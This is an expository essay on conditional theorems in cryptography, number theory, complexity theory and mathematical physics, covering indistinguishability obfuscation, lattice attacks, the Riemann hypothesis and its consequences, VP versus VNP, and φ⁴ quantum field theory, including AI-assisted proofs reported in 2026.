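Let (t*, F_K(t*) ⊕ m) be the ciphertext under attack. The proof changes this ciphertext and the published program in three steps, none of which an efficient attacker could notice.

1. Replace t* with a truly random string. Anyone who noticed would have broken G. There are 2^λ seeds but 2^(2λ) strings of the right length, so the chance that any seed gives t* is now at most 1 in 2^λ.
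2. Replace K in the published program with K{t*}. Since no seed gives t*, the program never needs F_K(t*), and both versions compute the same function. If both have the same size, iO makes them indistinguishable.
3. Replace F_K(t*) in the ciphertext with a random string. Anyone who noticed would have broken the punctured function. The ciphertext now contains no information about m.

The theorem needs only iO and one-way functions, since one-way functions are enough to build G and F. More applications soon followed. *Multiparty Key Exchange, Efficient Traitor Tracing, and More from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Boneh and Zhandry, 2013) showed how a group could agree on a secret key without a trusted setup. Each member publishes one value, whose size does not depend on the size of the group.

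### Broken maps and better assumptions

The weak point of the 2013 obfuscation candidate was its multilinear maps. Cryptographers had used bilinear maps for over a decade. Those maps come from elliptic curves and let people multiply two encoded numbers. The 2013 candidate had to multiply many more, which required new maps. In these new maps, a final result of zero appears as a small number that depends on the map's secrets. Attackers collected many such numbers and solved equations for the secrets.

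In 2015 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues used this idea to break one of the maps completely in its key-exchange setting. In 2016 Miles, Sahai and Zhandry used a related attack on several later iO candidates to distinguish obfuscations of equivalent programs, which should be indistinguishable under iO. In 2017 Chen, Gentry and Halevi attacked the 2013 candidate for programs with a particular structure.

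These attacks showed that particular constructions were insecure but left open whether iO exists. Sahai and Waters's theorem still held because its proof does not use multilinear maps.

Other cryptographers looked for constructions that multiply fewer encoded numbers together. Early improvements still needed products of more than 30, but by 2017 five were enough. A construction that needed products of only two could use ordinary bilinear maps. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) achieved this in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* by adding three other assumptions. They proved that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if the following four assumptions hold.

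- **SXDH** concerns a pair of groups of prime order with a bilinear map. In each group, given g, g^a and g^b, nobody can efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element.
- **LWE** (learning with errors) concerns linear equations in secret whole numbers, modulo a prime p, with a small random error added to each right-hand side. Nobody can efficiently tell these right-hand sides from random numbers.
- **LPN** (learning parity with noise) is similar, but most of the equations are exact and a small fraction have completely random errors. With ℓ secret numbers, the fraction is 1/ℓ^δ for some δ between 0 and 1.
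- **A PRG in NC⁰** is a generator that stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for some τ above 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

All four must hold even against attackers who run for subexponential time, roughly 2^(n^c) steps for some small constant c. One reason is that the proof compares two equivalent circuits one input at a time, and the number of inputs is exponential.

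The existence of iO is still conditional, because nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a proof of any one of them would show that P and NP differ. But cryptographers now have a plausible design for an obfuscator, and its security depends on whether four problems are as hard as they seem. Cryptographers had already studied versions of these problems for years for other reasons. In 2022 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed that one of the four assumptions, LWE, was unnecessary.

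### Obfuscation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet run these constructions on a computer. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin calls the running time of the most rigorous ones "galactic". It is polynomial, but somewhere above λ^10, where λ is the security parameter. Since λ is usually at least 100, λ^10 is usually at least 10^20. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) puts the time for one run beyond the lifetime of the universe. It also describes diamond iO, a much faster construction that is still infeasible and depends on newer, less tested assumptions about lattices.

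Another approach, local mixing, repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different gates that do the same job. No theorem reduces its security to a known hard problem. According to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), the designers of local mixing hope to gain confidence in it as cryptographers did with hash functions, through repeated attacks and repairs. They hope to use AI to do three decades of that work in a few years.

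A large quantum computer would break the bilinear-map assumption, and according to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), no known construction of iO is both quantum-safe and based on well-founded assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates for quantum-safe iO with less support, including one that combines NTRU, an older lattice problem, with a new problem called Equivocal LWE.

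Researchers are now proving applications of iO for quantum programs before it has been constructed, as they did earlier with iO for classical programs. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) examines what cryptography would follow from quantum iO if quantum computers cannot solve every NP problem efficiently. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) develops applications of quantum iO and suggests a quantum form of local mixing as a way to build it, but does not give a construction. This time there is also some evidence about why a construction is hard to find, because the separation result suggests that the usual methods of proof will not derive quantum iO from falsifiable assumptions. An assumption is falsifiable if a tester can efficiently check a claimed attack on it, and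 most standard cryptographic assumptions are falsifiable.

### A stronger assumption that lost credibility

Barak and colleagues also defined differing-inputs obfuscation, which covers circuits that compute different functions. Under this definition, any attacker who can tell the obfuscations of two circuits apart can be used to find an input on which the circuits differ. So if nobody can find such an input, nobody can tell the obfuscations apart. In 2013 cryptographers assumed that this kind of obfuscation exists and proved several applications, including a way to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length.

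A year later, Garg, Gentry, Halevi and Wichs gave a reason to doubt the version those applications rely on, which allows that the attacker may have extra information about the circuits. They considered two circuits that each accept a message and a digital signature. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 when the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can find an input on which they differ.

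Suppose the attacker also has a program P that contains the signing key. P takes a circuit, computes a short digest of it, signs the digest, runs the circuit on the digest and signature, and outputs the resulting bit. As in the earlier self-feeding trick, the attacker can run P on the obfuscated circuit to learn which circuit it is. P returns only one bit and signs a different digest for each circuit, so the attacker can't use it to read out a whole signature. If someone can obfuscate P well enough to hide the key and all valid signatures, differing-inputs obfuscation fails, because the attacker can tell the circuits apart but still can't find an input on which they differ.

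The refutation is also conditional, since it assumes a special-purpose obfuscator for P. The paper treats that assumption as more plausible than differing-inputs obfuscation for all circuits, so it calls the latter implausible rather than impossible. Some of the earlier work could be recovered, because Boyle, Chung and Pass proved in 2014 that any iO has the differing-inputs property for circuits that differ on only polynomially many inputs.

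### Public-key and homomorphic encryption

Public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman had assumed could exist, arrived much sooner. In 1977, a year after their proposal, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised RSA, a public-key scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Diffie and Hellman were right that public-key encryption was possible, but RSA, the first practical scheme, did not need the one-way compiler they had suggested.

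In basic RSA, multiplying two encrypted messages gives an encryption of their product. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether some scheme would allow any computation on encrypted data, a capability now called fully homomorphic encryption. Barak and colleagues described how an obfuscator would provide it. The key's owner would publish an obfuscated program that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result.

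In 2009, Craig Gentry constructed a fully homomorphic encryption scheme without an obfuscator, and the key step was another conditional theorem. In such schemes, every operation adds noise to the encrypted data, and too much noise makes decryption fail. Gentry proved that if a scheme can run its own decryption program on encrypted data, with room for one more operation, then users can keep reducing the noise and continue computing. This replaced a vague goal with a precise requirement, which Gentry met with a scheme built from lattices.

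### Structured lattices lose ground

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption on lattice problems such as LWE partly because these seem hard to solve even for quantum computers. In plain LWE, the coefficients of the equations are independent random numbers. To make keys smaller and calculations faster, designers often derive the coefficients from a few polynomials instead. The resulting problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, involve lattices with extra algebraic structure, which many cryptographers assumed would not help attackers much.

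On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits it. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR, and one called it a theoretical surprise (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). According to a panel of cryptographers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack covers certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, over a common family of polynomial rings. When the number of components (the rank) is fixed, the attack runs in time n^(O(log n)), where n is the degree of the ring. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

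The consequences differ from scheme to scheme.

- **ML-KEM and ML-DSA**, the US post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures, use this kind of structure, but the attack does not break them. They keep n at 256 and gain security by raising the rank, while the attack's advantage appears as n grows. CIRG estimates that breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need.
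- **FN-DSA**, a signature scheme based on NTRU, is not broken either. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends reassessing the strength of all three schemes.
- **Mainstream schemes based on unstructured lattices**, including plain LWE, face no new attack. Other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind them.
- **Attacks by ordinary computers** did not improve against any mainstream lattice scheme in this work. CIRG treats as separate some slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices, which use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

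The attack is also separate from the weaknesses in current internet cryptography that both companies confirmed a few days later. Those weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). Torpey (2026) reported in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* that, as of 6 December, the companies had not said which algorithms are affected.

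Whether the lattice attack makes earlier conditional theorems vacuous depends on how much hardness they assume. Some proofs assume only that no quantum computer can solve the structured problem in polynomial time, and the attack does not refute this because its running time is not polynomial. Other proofs assume that the problem resists subexponential-time quantum attacks. That assumption is now false for the versions of the problem that the attack covers, so theorems that rely on it for those versions are vacuous.

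The new attack does not affect Jain, Lin and Sahai's 2020 construction, which needs subexponential hardness of LWE but uses the unstructured version. Anyone who tries to make iO both faster and quantum-safe by switching to structured lattices will have to avoid the versions the attack applies to or find a proof that works with a weaker assumption.

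## When the hypothesis is proved, refuted or no longer needed

Nobody has proved the assumptions behind iO. The Riemann hypothesis is a much older assumption, and according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), number theorists had derived hundreds of results from it by the time Alpöge and Claude proved it. Many of those results became unconditional at once. Others are still conditional because they assume a stronger hypothesis with almost the same name. Mathematicians had already found ways to prove some of the results without the hypothesis.

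### Three hypotheses with similar names

The zeta function is the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

extended to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a smooth estimate. If they all lie on the line, the error is not much larger than √x.

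A Dirichlet L-function has the same form, but each term is multiplied by a weight χ(n) that depends only on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number. When that number is 4, one such function is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of all these functions lie on the same line. It implies similarly precise estimates for the number of primes with a particular remainder, such as primes that end in 7.

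The third version concerns number fields. Adding a root of a polynomial, such as √2, to the rational numbers gives a number field, and each number field has its own Dedekind zeta function. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this version the extended Riemann hypothesis, but in many papers that assume "GRH", the name refers to this version.

Alpöge's release of 20 November 2026, which has 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files, proves the first two versions. The certificate in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers the Riemann hypothesis but not the Dirichlet version, as Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) points out.

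Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked both. The release contains five main theorems, and Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why their Lean statements express the two hypotheses. Every file compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked separately. (A readable account will take longer: Rubinstein's 265-page draft still relies on thirteen unproved statements.)

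### A test for primes

In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for primes whose guarantee depended on the Dirichlet version. Take an odd number n and write n − 1 = 2^k · d, with d odd. Choose a base a and look at the remainders on division by n of

a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), …, a^(n−1).

If n is prime and does not divide a, the last remainder is 1. Each remainder after the first is the square of the one before, modulo n, and modulo a prime only 1 and −1 have square 1. So either the first remainder is 1, or some remainder before the last is n − 1, which equals −1 modulo n. If neither happens, n is composite.

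For n = 2047, n − 1 = 2 × 1023, so the test checks only a^1023, which must leave remainder 1 or 2046 when divided by 2047 for n to pass. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves remainder 1 and 1023 = 11 × 93, 2^1023 also leaves remainder 1. So 2047 passes with base 2, even though it equals 23 × 89. But 3^1023 leaves remainder 1565, which proves that 2047 is composite without revealing its factors.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop trying bases. If n is composite, the bases that fail to expose it all lie in a set of remainders that is closed under multiplication and leaves out some remainders coprime to n. Some weight function χ then equals 1 on the whole set but not on every remainder coprime to n. Under the generalised hypothesis, the values of χ at the primes largely cancel out, so χ cannot stay at 1 for very long as the primes increase. Eric Bach later proved, under the same hypothesis, that χ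 must take a value other than 1 at some a below 2(ln n)², and this a exposes n. For 2047 the bound is about 116.2, so bases up to 116 suffice. For a 100-digit number it is at most about 106,000.

Miller's test therefore runs in polynomial time, and its guarantee has been unconditional since November 2026. However, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had already found an unconditional polynomial-time test, known as AKS, in 2002. It uses the fact that if a and n have no common factor, the polynomials (X + a)^n and X^n + a have the same coefficients modulo n exactly when n is prime. Comparing all n + 1 coefficients would take too long, so AKS compares the polynomials' remainders on division by X^r − 1 for a fairly small r. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved, without using the zeta function, that checking a limited number of values of a is enough.

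AKS proved without the hypothesis that a polynomial-time test exists. Miller's result had been good evidence of this for 26 years. Proving the hypothesis would still give a faster proven test, because Miller's test needs roughly (ln n)^4 steps with fast arithmetic, while the best proven versions of AKS need roughly (ln n)^6. Most software doesn't need either guarantee. Michael Rabin showed that at least three quarters of all bases reveal that a composite number is composite, so 40 random bases all fail to do so with probability at most 1 in 4^40.

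### Artin's conjecture needs a different hypothesis

A number g is a primitive root modulo a prime p if its powers leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 when divided by p. For example, 10 is a primitive root modulo 7, since its powers leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. It is not a primitive root modulo 11, since its powers leave only 10 and 1. In 1927 Emil Artin conjectured that every integer except −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root modulo infinitely many primes. Christopher Hooley proved this assuming the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, as Johnston and Naik (2026) recount in *The least prime with a given primitive root*.

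If p does not divide g, then g is not a primitive root modulo p exactly when, for some prime q dividing p − 1, g has a q-th root modulo p. To count the primes p for which this happens for a given q, Hooley used the number field obtained by adding the complex q-th roots of 1 and a q-th root of g to the rational numbers. The argument needs precise information about the zeta functions of infinitely many such fields, most of which are not products of Dirichlet L-functions.

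On 29 November 2026 Axiom extended the new method to some number fields. Axiom's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) covers totally real fields, which are generated by a root of a polynomial whose roots are all real, and CM fields, which come from totally real fields by adding square roots of certain negative numbers. The Lean proof covers only the deduction of the result from three published theorems.

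Hooley's fields for odd q are generally neither totally real nor CM. They are not totally real because they contain non-real numbers. In a CM field that is Galois over the rationals, complex conjugation commutes with every symmetry, and in Hooley's fields it does not. On 1 December, Cook (2026) still described the full number-field version of the hypothesis as unproved in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*. Hooley's theorem therefore remains conditional as he stated it.

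Many other results also assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to *Cyclicity of Drinfeld modules modulo primes in arithmetic progressions* (2026), Jean-Pierre Serre assumed the version for number fields in 1978 to estimate how often, as the prime p varies, the points of an elliptic curve modulo p form a cyclic group. In a cyclic group, repeatedly adding one point reaches all the others. In *Rigorous Methods for Computational Number Theory*, de Boer, Pellet-Mary and Wesolowski (2025) assume the same version to prove that an algorithm can compute class groups and unit groups, two basic invariants of a number field, in subexponential time for every number field.

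Hooley's conditional theorem on Artin's conjecture may no longer be needed. An OpenAI manuscript dated 4 October 2026 is titled *Primitive roots for every admissible integer base*. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, mentions that recent work on the conjecture proves a much weaker statement than the one Hooley assumed, namely that certain L-functions over some number fields have no zeros with real part above 1 − 10^(−6). But Johnston and Naik, also writing in October, still call Hooley's theorem the most notable result, so it would be premature to consider the conjecture settled based on a title alone.

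### Siegel zeros and twin primes

Hooley assumed that certain zeros do not exist, but in 1983 Roger Heath-Brown worked from the opposite assumption. Let χ be a Dirichlet character modulo q that takes only the values 1, −1 and 0. A Siegel zero is a real zero β of its L-function so close to 1 that 1 − β is less than a small constant divided by ln q. For most of the twentieth century and well into the twenty-first, nobody could prove that Siegel zeros do not exist.

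Heath-Brown proved that if there are infinitely many Siegel zeros, with 1 − β becoming ever smaller compared with 1/ln q, then there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A Siegel zero helps because it would force χ(p) to equal −1 for nearly all primes p in a long range. For products of such primes, χ(n) would then usually be 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. Standard sieve methods have great trouble distinguishing even from odd here, which is a major obstacle to finding twin primes, but the remainder of n modulo q would nearly always show which it is.

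The Dirichlet version of the Riemann hypothesis rules out Siegel zeros, since it allows no zeros with real part between 1/2 and 1. Heath-Brown's theorem is therefore now vacuous and gives no information about whether there are infinitely many twin primes. Before 2026, anyone trying to prove the twin prime conjecture could assume that the sequence of Siegel zeros in his hypothesis did not exist, because Heath-Brown had proved the conjecture in the other case. Nobody completed a proof that way, and a proof no longer needs Heath-Brown's case.

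### Proving the theorem both ways

In the 1930s number theorists did complete such a proof. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in number fields. With √−5 available, for instance,

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors can be broken down further. The class number h measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a field, and h = 1 means that it holds. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured, in the language of his time, that for the fields obtained by adding √−d, h grows without limit as d does.

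Taking d so that −d is the field's discriminant, its standard measure of size, we have for d above 4

L(1, χ) = πh/√d,

where χ is the weight function that belongs to the field. If h stayed small while d grew, L(1, χ) would become tiny, which would put a real zero of the L-function very close to 1. Erich Hecke showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, this cannot happen, so h must grow.

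In 1933 and 1934 Max Deuring, Louis Mordell and Hans Heilbronn studied what happens if the hypothesis is false, so that some L-function has a zero off the line. Zeros of different L-functions cannot both lie too close to 1. By a more general form of this effect, now called Deuring-Heilbronn repulsion, a single zero off the line keeps L(1, χ) from becoming too small whenever d is large enough. Heilbronn proved that h grows without limit in this case too. Gauss's conjecture therefore holds whether the hypothesis is true or false, and it was proved without settling the hypothesis.

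In the second case the rate of growth depends on where the unknown zero is, so the proof gave no way to calculate how large d must be before h exceeds 1. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, describes how this affected the list of fields with h = 1. Mathematicians knew nine of them, given by d = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163 (here d is the number under the root). In 1934 Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there is at most one more, but they could not say how large its d might be. Kurt Heegner ruled it out in 1952 by another method. Dorian Goldfeld's work of 1976 gave an explicit limit of e^7000 for a tenth d, which Joseph Oesterlé later reduced to e^55.

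The November proof makes the second case vacuous, and the first case gives limits that can be calculated. The tenth field is known not to exist, but Tao had already found a new use for it in October, when several new arguments excluded Siegel zeros. He asked people to use AI tools to extract an upper limit on d from each argument, without using Heegner's result. A low enough limit would give a new proof that there are only nine fields, and comparing the limits would also show which arguments are strongest.

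### How much of the hypothesis was needed

Before Alpöge's proof, a manuscript in the October release announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had proved a weaker result, that the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. A statement of this kind, with any fixed limit below 1, is called a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis lowers the limit to 1/2.

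In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Prime counts show why the difference often doesn't matter. There are about 10^38 primes below 10^40. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the full hypothesis limits the error in the standard estimate to about 10^20, and the 7/8 result limits it to about 10^35. The second limit is far larger, but still only about a thousandth of the total. A theorem that only needs the error to be much smaller than the main term can often use either limit.

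With no zeros above 7/8, Miller's test needs at most a constant times (ln n)^8 bases instead of 2(ln n)². This is still polynomial in ln n, so the theoretical conclusion still holds, but for a 100-digit number (ln n)^8 is about 8 × 10^18, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The 7/8 limit also excludes Siegel zeros, which lie very close to 1, so Heath-Brown's theorem had already become vacuous in October.

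Other researchers soon extended the weaker result to number fields. On 12 October, Thorner and Dean Cureton proved a limit of 1 − 1/6000 for every number field, which they lowered to 31/32 in their second version. Liu (2026) lowered it to about 0.8749 on 20 October in *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields*. This work remained useful after the November proof because nobody has proved the full hypothesis for all number fields. Axiom also used the limit of 31/32 throughout its proof for totally real fields.

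Some conditional work was useful for a much shorter time. The de Bruijn-Newman constant Λ is at most 0 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Gomila (2026) published an unconditional upper bound in August, in *Λ ≤ 0.1787854*. In October, *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) improved it by assuming OpenAI's 7/8 theorem, whose proof had not been examined for that paper. The conditional theorem would have stayed correct even if OpenAI's proof had failed. OpenAI's theorem was true, so the bound held, but a few weeks later the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis gave Λ ≤ 0. Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao had proved in 2018 that Λ is at least 0, so Λ = 0.

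### Quantum computers and random inputs

Complexity theorists also saw a long-standing assumption proved that month. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials in order to understand when quantum computers need far fewer looks at their input than ordinary ones. Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and suppose that p always takes values between 0 and 1. The influence of variable i is the average, over all inputs x, of

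(p(x) − p(x with variable i flipped))².

Let V be the variance of p, its average squared distance from its mean. The conjecture is that some variable has influence at least c(V/d)^k, where c and k are fixed positive constants. This bound does not depend on n, the number of variables. A simple averaging argument guarantees an influence of only 4V/n, which is a very weak bound when n is large.

Aaronson and Ambainis proved what would follow for quantum algorithms. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries to an n-bit input and then answers yes or no, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary algorithm can estimate this probability as follows.

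1. Find the variable with the most influence on the polynomial and read that bit of the input.
2. Substitute the bit's value, which leaves a polynomial in fewer variables.
3. Repeat until the variance is small, then output the polynomial's average.

The influences of all the variables initially add up to at most 2T. Reading a bit lowers the expected total by that bit's influence, which by the conjecture is substantial as long as the variance is not small. For any ε and δ, the process therefore usually stops after a number of readings polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ, and this is enough to give the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

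In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood it. The simulation theorem is now unconditional. On most inputs, an ordinary computer can estimate a quantum computer's answer to a yes-or-no question without needing exponentially more queries.

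This is consistent with the famous quantum speedups. Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, relies on periodic inputs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. The theorem also does not cover search problems, where the answer is a long string. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum advantage for one such problem on random inputs.

The theorem also concerns only how many bits an algorithm reads, and finding the most influential variable may take a very long time. To get a result about running time, Aaronson and Ambainis added a second assumption, that a computer can count the solutions of a logical formula in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists think is false. That version of their theorem still depends on an unproved assumption, even though the conjecture has now been proved.

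### What the permanent settles

A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For larger matrices the two formulas also differ only in their signs, but there is a fast way to compute determinants and nobody has found one for permanents. In 1979 Leslie Valiant turned this difference into a conjecture about arithmetic circuits, which compute polynomials by addition and multiplication. VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that have circuits of polynomial size. VNP also includes certain sums with exponentially many terms, such as the permanent. The conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

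Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP over ordinary numbers on 23 November 2026, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Valiant had shown that the permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in VNP, so it now provably lacks small circuits. The same is true of every equally hard polynomial, such as the one that lists all the round trips through a graph that visit every vertex once. Peter Bürgisser had proved that if VP ≠ VNP, some polynomials in VNP are neither in VP nor among the hardest. His conclusion now holds unconditionally over the numbers that the new proofs cover, but finite fields need a separate argument.

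Other theorems need a stronger hypothesis than VP ≠ VNP. A computer can test whether an arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial by trying random inputs, which is fast and almost always gives the right answer. Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed in 2003 how to replace the random choices with a fixed list if the permanent is hard enough. If VP ≠ VNP, circuits for the permanent must be larger than any polynomial, and the resulting method takes subexponential time, at least for infinitely many input sizes. If the circuits must be exponentially large, the method takes only quasi-polynomial time, but VP ≠ VNP alone does not give this lower bound.

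VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP either. In 2000 Bürgisser proved that if the Riemann hypothesis for number fields holds and VP equals VNP over the complex numbers, then small Boolean circuits can solve every problem in NP. The equality is now known to be false, so the theorem is vacuous whether or not the number-field hypothesis holds. The theorem also means that if some NP problem needs large circuits and the hypothesis is true, then VP ≠ VNP. That was once a reason to believe VP ≠ VNP, but a proof of VP ≠ VNP does not show that any NP problem needs large circuits.

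Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a result in the other direction. If an efficient method without random choices can test whether circuits compute zero, then either the permanent has no small arithmetic circuits or some problem in NEXP has no small Boolean circuits, or both. (NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.) Researchers often cited this theorem to explain why such a method would be hard to find, since either conclusion would have been a breakthrough. The first conclusion is now known, so the theorem as stated no longer gives anything new. Complexity theorists need a version that leaves out the permanent to learn about NEXP from such a method.

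## Physics with missing mathematical objects: quantum fields, fluids and string vacua

Physicists often calculate with mathematical objects that nobody has constructed. Quantum field theory, which describes electrons, photons and the other known particles, gives some of the most accurate predictions in science, but nobody has mathematically constructed the interacting four-dimensional theories behind those predictions. Physicists can keep using these theories because experiments test the results. Fluid dynamics and string theory also have large programmes of conditional research, and the main fluid question was settled in 2026.

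### Theorems about any quantum field

In the 1950s Arthur Wightman and Lars Gårding wrote down what a quantum field should be. In plain words, the requirements are these.

- The states of the world are vectors in a Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, usually of infinite dimension), and the theory obeys the symmetries of special relativity.
- No observer ever finds a negative total energy.
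- Exactly one state, the vacuum, looks the same to all observers.
- A field assigns an operator, something that acts on states, to each small region of spacetime. Single points won't do, because the fluctuations there are infinite.
- If light cannot travel between two regions, their field operators either commute, so that their order makes no difference, or anticommute, so that swapping them changes only the sign.
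- Applying field operators to the vacuum can bring us as close as we like to any state.

Res Jost showed in 1957 that every theory of this kind has PCT symmetry: physics stays the same if we swap particles with antiparticles, reflect space and reverse time, all at once. The surprising part is where the reversal comes from. In units where light has speed 1, a change of velocity along the x-axis mixes time and position:

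t′ = t cosh η + x sinh η,  x′ = t sinh η + x cosh η.

No real η turns (t, x) into (−t, −x). But because energies are never negative, the vacuum averages of products of fields extend to complex coordinates, and the symmetry extends with them. We can then set η = iπ, which makes cosh η = −1 and sinh η = 0, so t and x both change sign. A half-turn reverses y and z. The requirement about distant regions lets us put the operators back in their original order, which gives PCT symmetry.

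A particle and its antiparticle therefore have exactly the same mass. In 2022 physicists at CERN compared protons with antiprotons and found that their charge-to-mass ratios matched to within 16 parts in a trillion.

The spin-statistics theorem requires fields of spin 0, 1 or 2 to commute at spacelike separation and fields of spin 1/2 or 3/2 to anticommute. A field that breaks this rule is zero everywhere. Electrons have spin 1/2, so no two can share a state, which is why atoms have shells.

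These theorems were never vacuous, because free fields satisfy all the requirements, and physicists knew about free fields before Wightman wrote the list. But the particles of a free field pass through each other without any effect, unlike real particles, which collide. Until someone constructed an interacting field, the only examples might have been uninteresting ones, like the constant functions in the story of the Princeton thesis.

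### Interacting fields in two and three dimensions

The simplest candidate is φ⁴ theory, in which the field φ is a single number at each point. Mathematicians usually treat time as imaginary, which turns the quantum theory into a probability distribution over possible fields. Each field gets a weight e^(−S), where

S = ∫ (½|∇φ|² + ½m²φ² + λφ⁴) dx,

and λ sets the strength of the interaction. Nobody can define this distribution directly on all functions. On a finite grid of points with spacing a, however, it is an ordinary integral over finitely many numbers, so the plan is to start there, enlarge the grid and shrink a to zero.

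As a shrinks, the average of φ² grows without limit, like log(1/a) in two dimensions, 1/a in three and 1/a² in four. The terms in S must therefore change with a to cancel the growth. The difficulty depends on the number of spacetime dimensions d, because the interaction's effective strength at distance a is about λa^(4−d). When d is 2 or 3, this strength tends to zero as a shrinks, and a few corrections are enough. When d is 4, the factor of a disappears, so shrinking a no longer makes the cancellation easier.

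James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe began constructing the two-dimensional theory in the late 1960s. In 1974, with Thomas Spencer, they proved that it meets all of Wightman's requirements when the interaction is weak. In 1976, Joel Feldman and Konrad Osterwalder, and separately Jacques Magnen and Roland Sénéor, did the same for three dimensions. Wightman's requirements are therefore compatible with interaction, although these examples have fewer than the four dimensions of physical spacetime.

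### The lattice route fails in four dimensions

Michael Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich independently proved around 1982 that in five or more dimensions the limit of the lattice φ⁴ models doesn't interact. Four dimensions took much longer. In 2021 Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that there, too, every limit of the standard models is Gaussian, even if λ varies with a. In a Gaussian theory the two-point averages determine everything else. In particular, for any four points,

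⟨φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄⟩ = ⟨φ₁φ₂⟩⟨φ₃φ₄⟩ + ⟨φ₁φ₃⟩⟨φ₂φ₄⟩ + ⟨φ₁φ₄⟩⟨φ₂φ₃⟩,

and the particles do not scatter.

The proof rewrites the difference between the two sides in terms of random paths on the grid and bounds it using the chance that two such paths meet. Random paths often cross in three dimensions but almost always miss each other in five or more. Four dimensions is the borderline case, and Aizenman and Duminil-Copin had to show that the relevant chance still shrinks to zero, although only by a power of a logarithm.

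This rules out one way of constructing φ⁴ theory but leaves open whether any interacting scalar field exists in four dimensions. It also covers only a one-component field on its own, whereas the Higgs field has four components and interacts with other fields.

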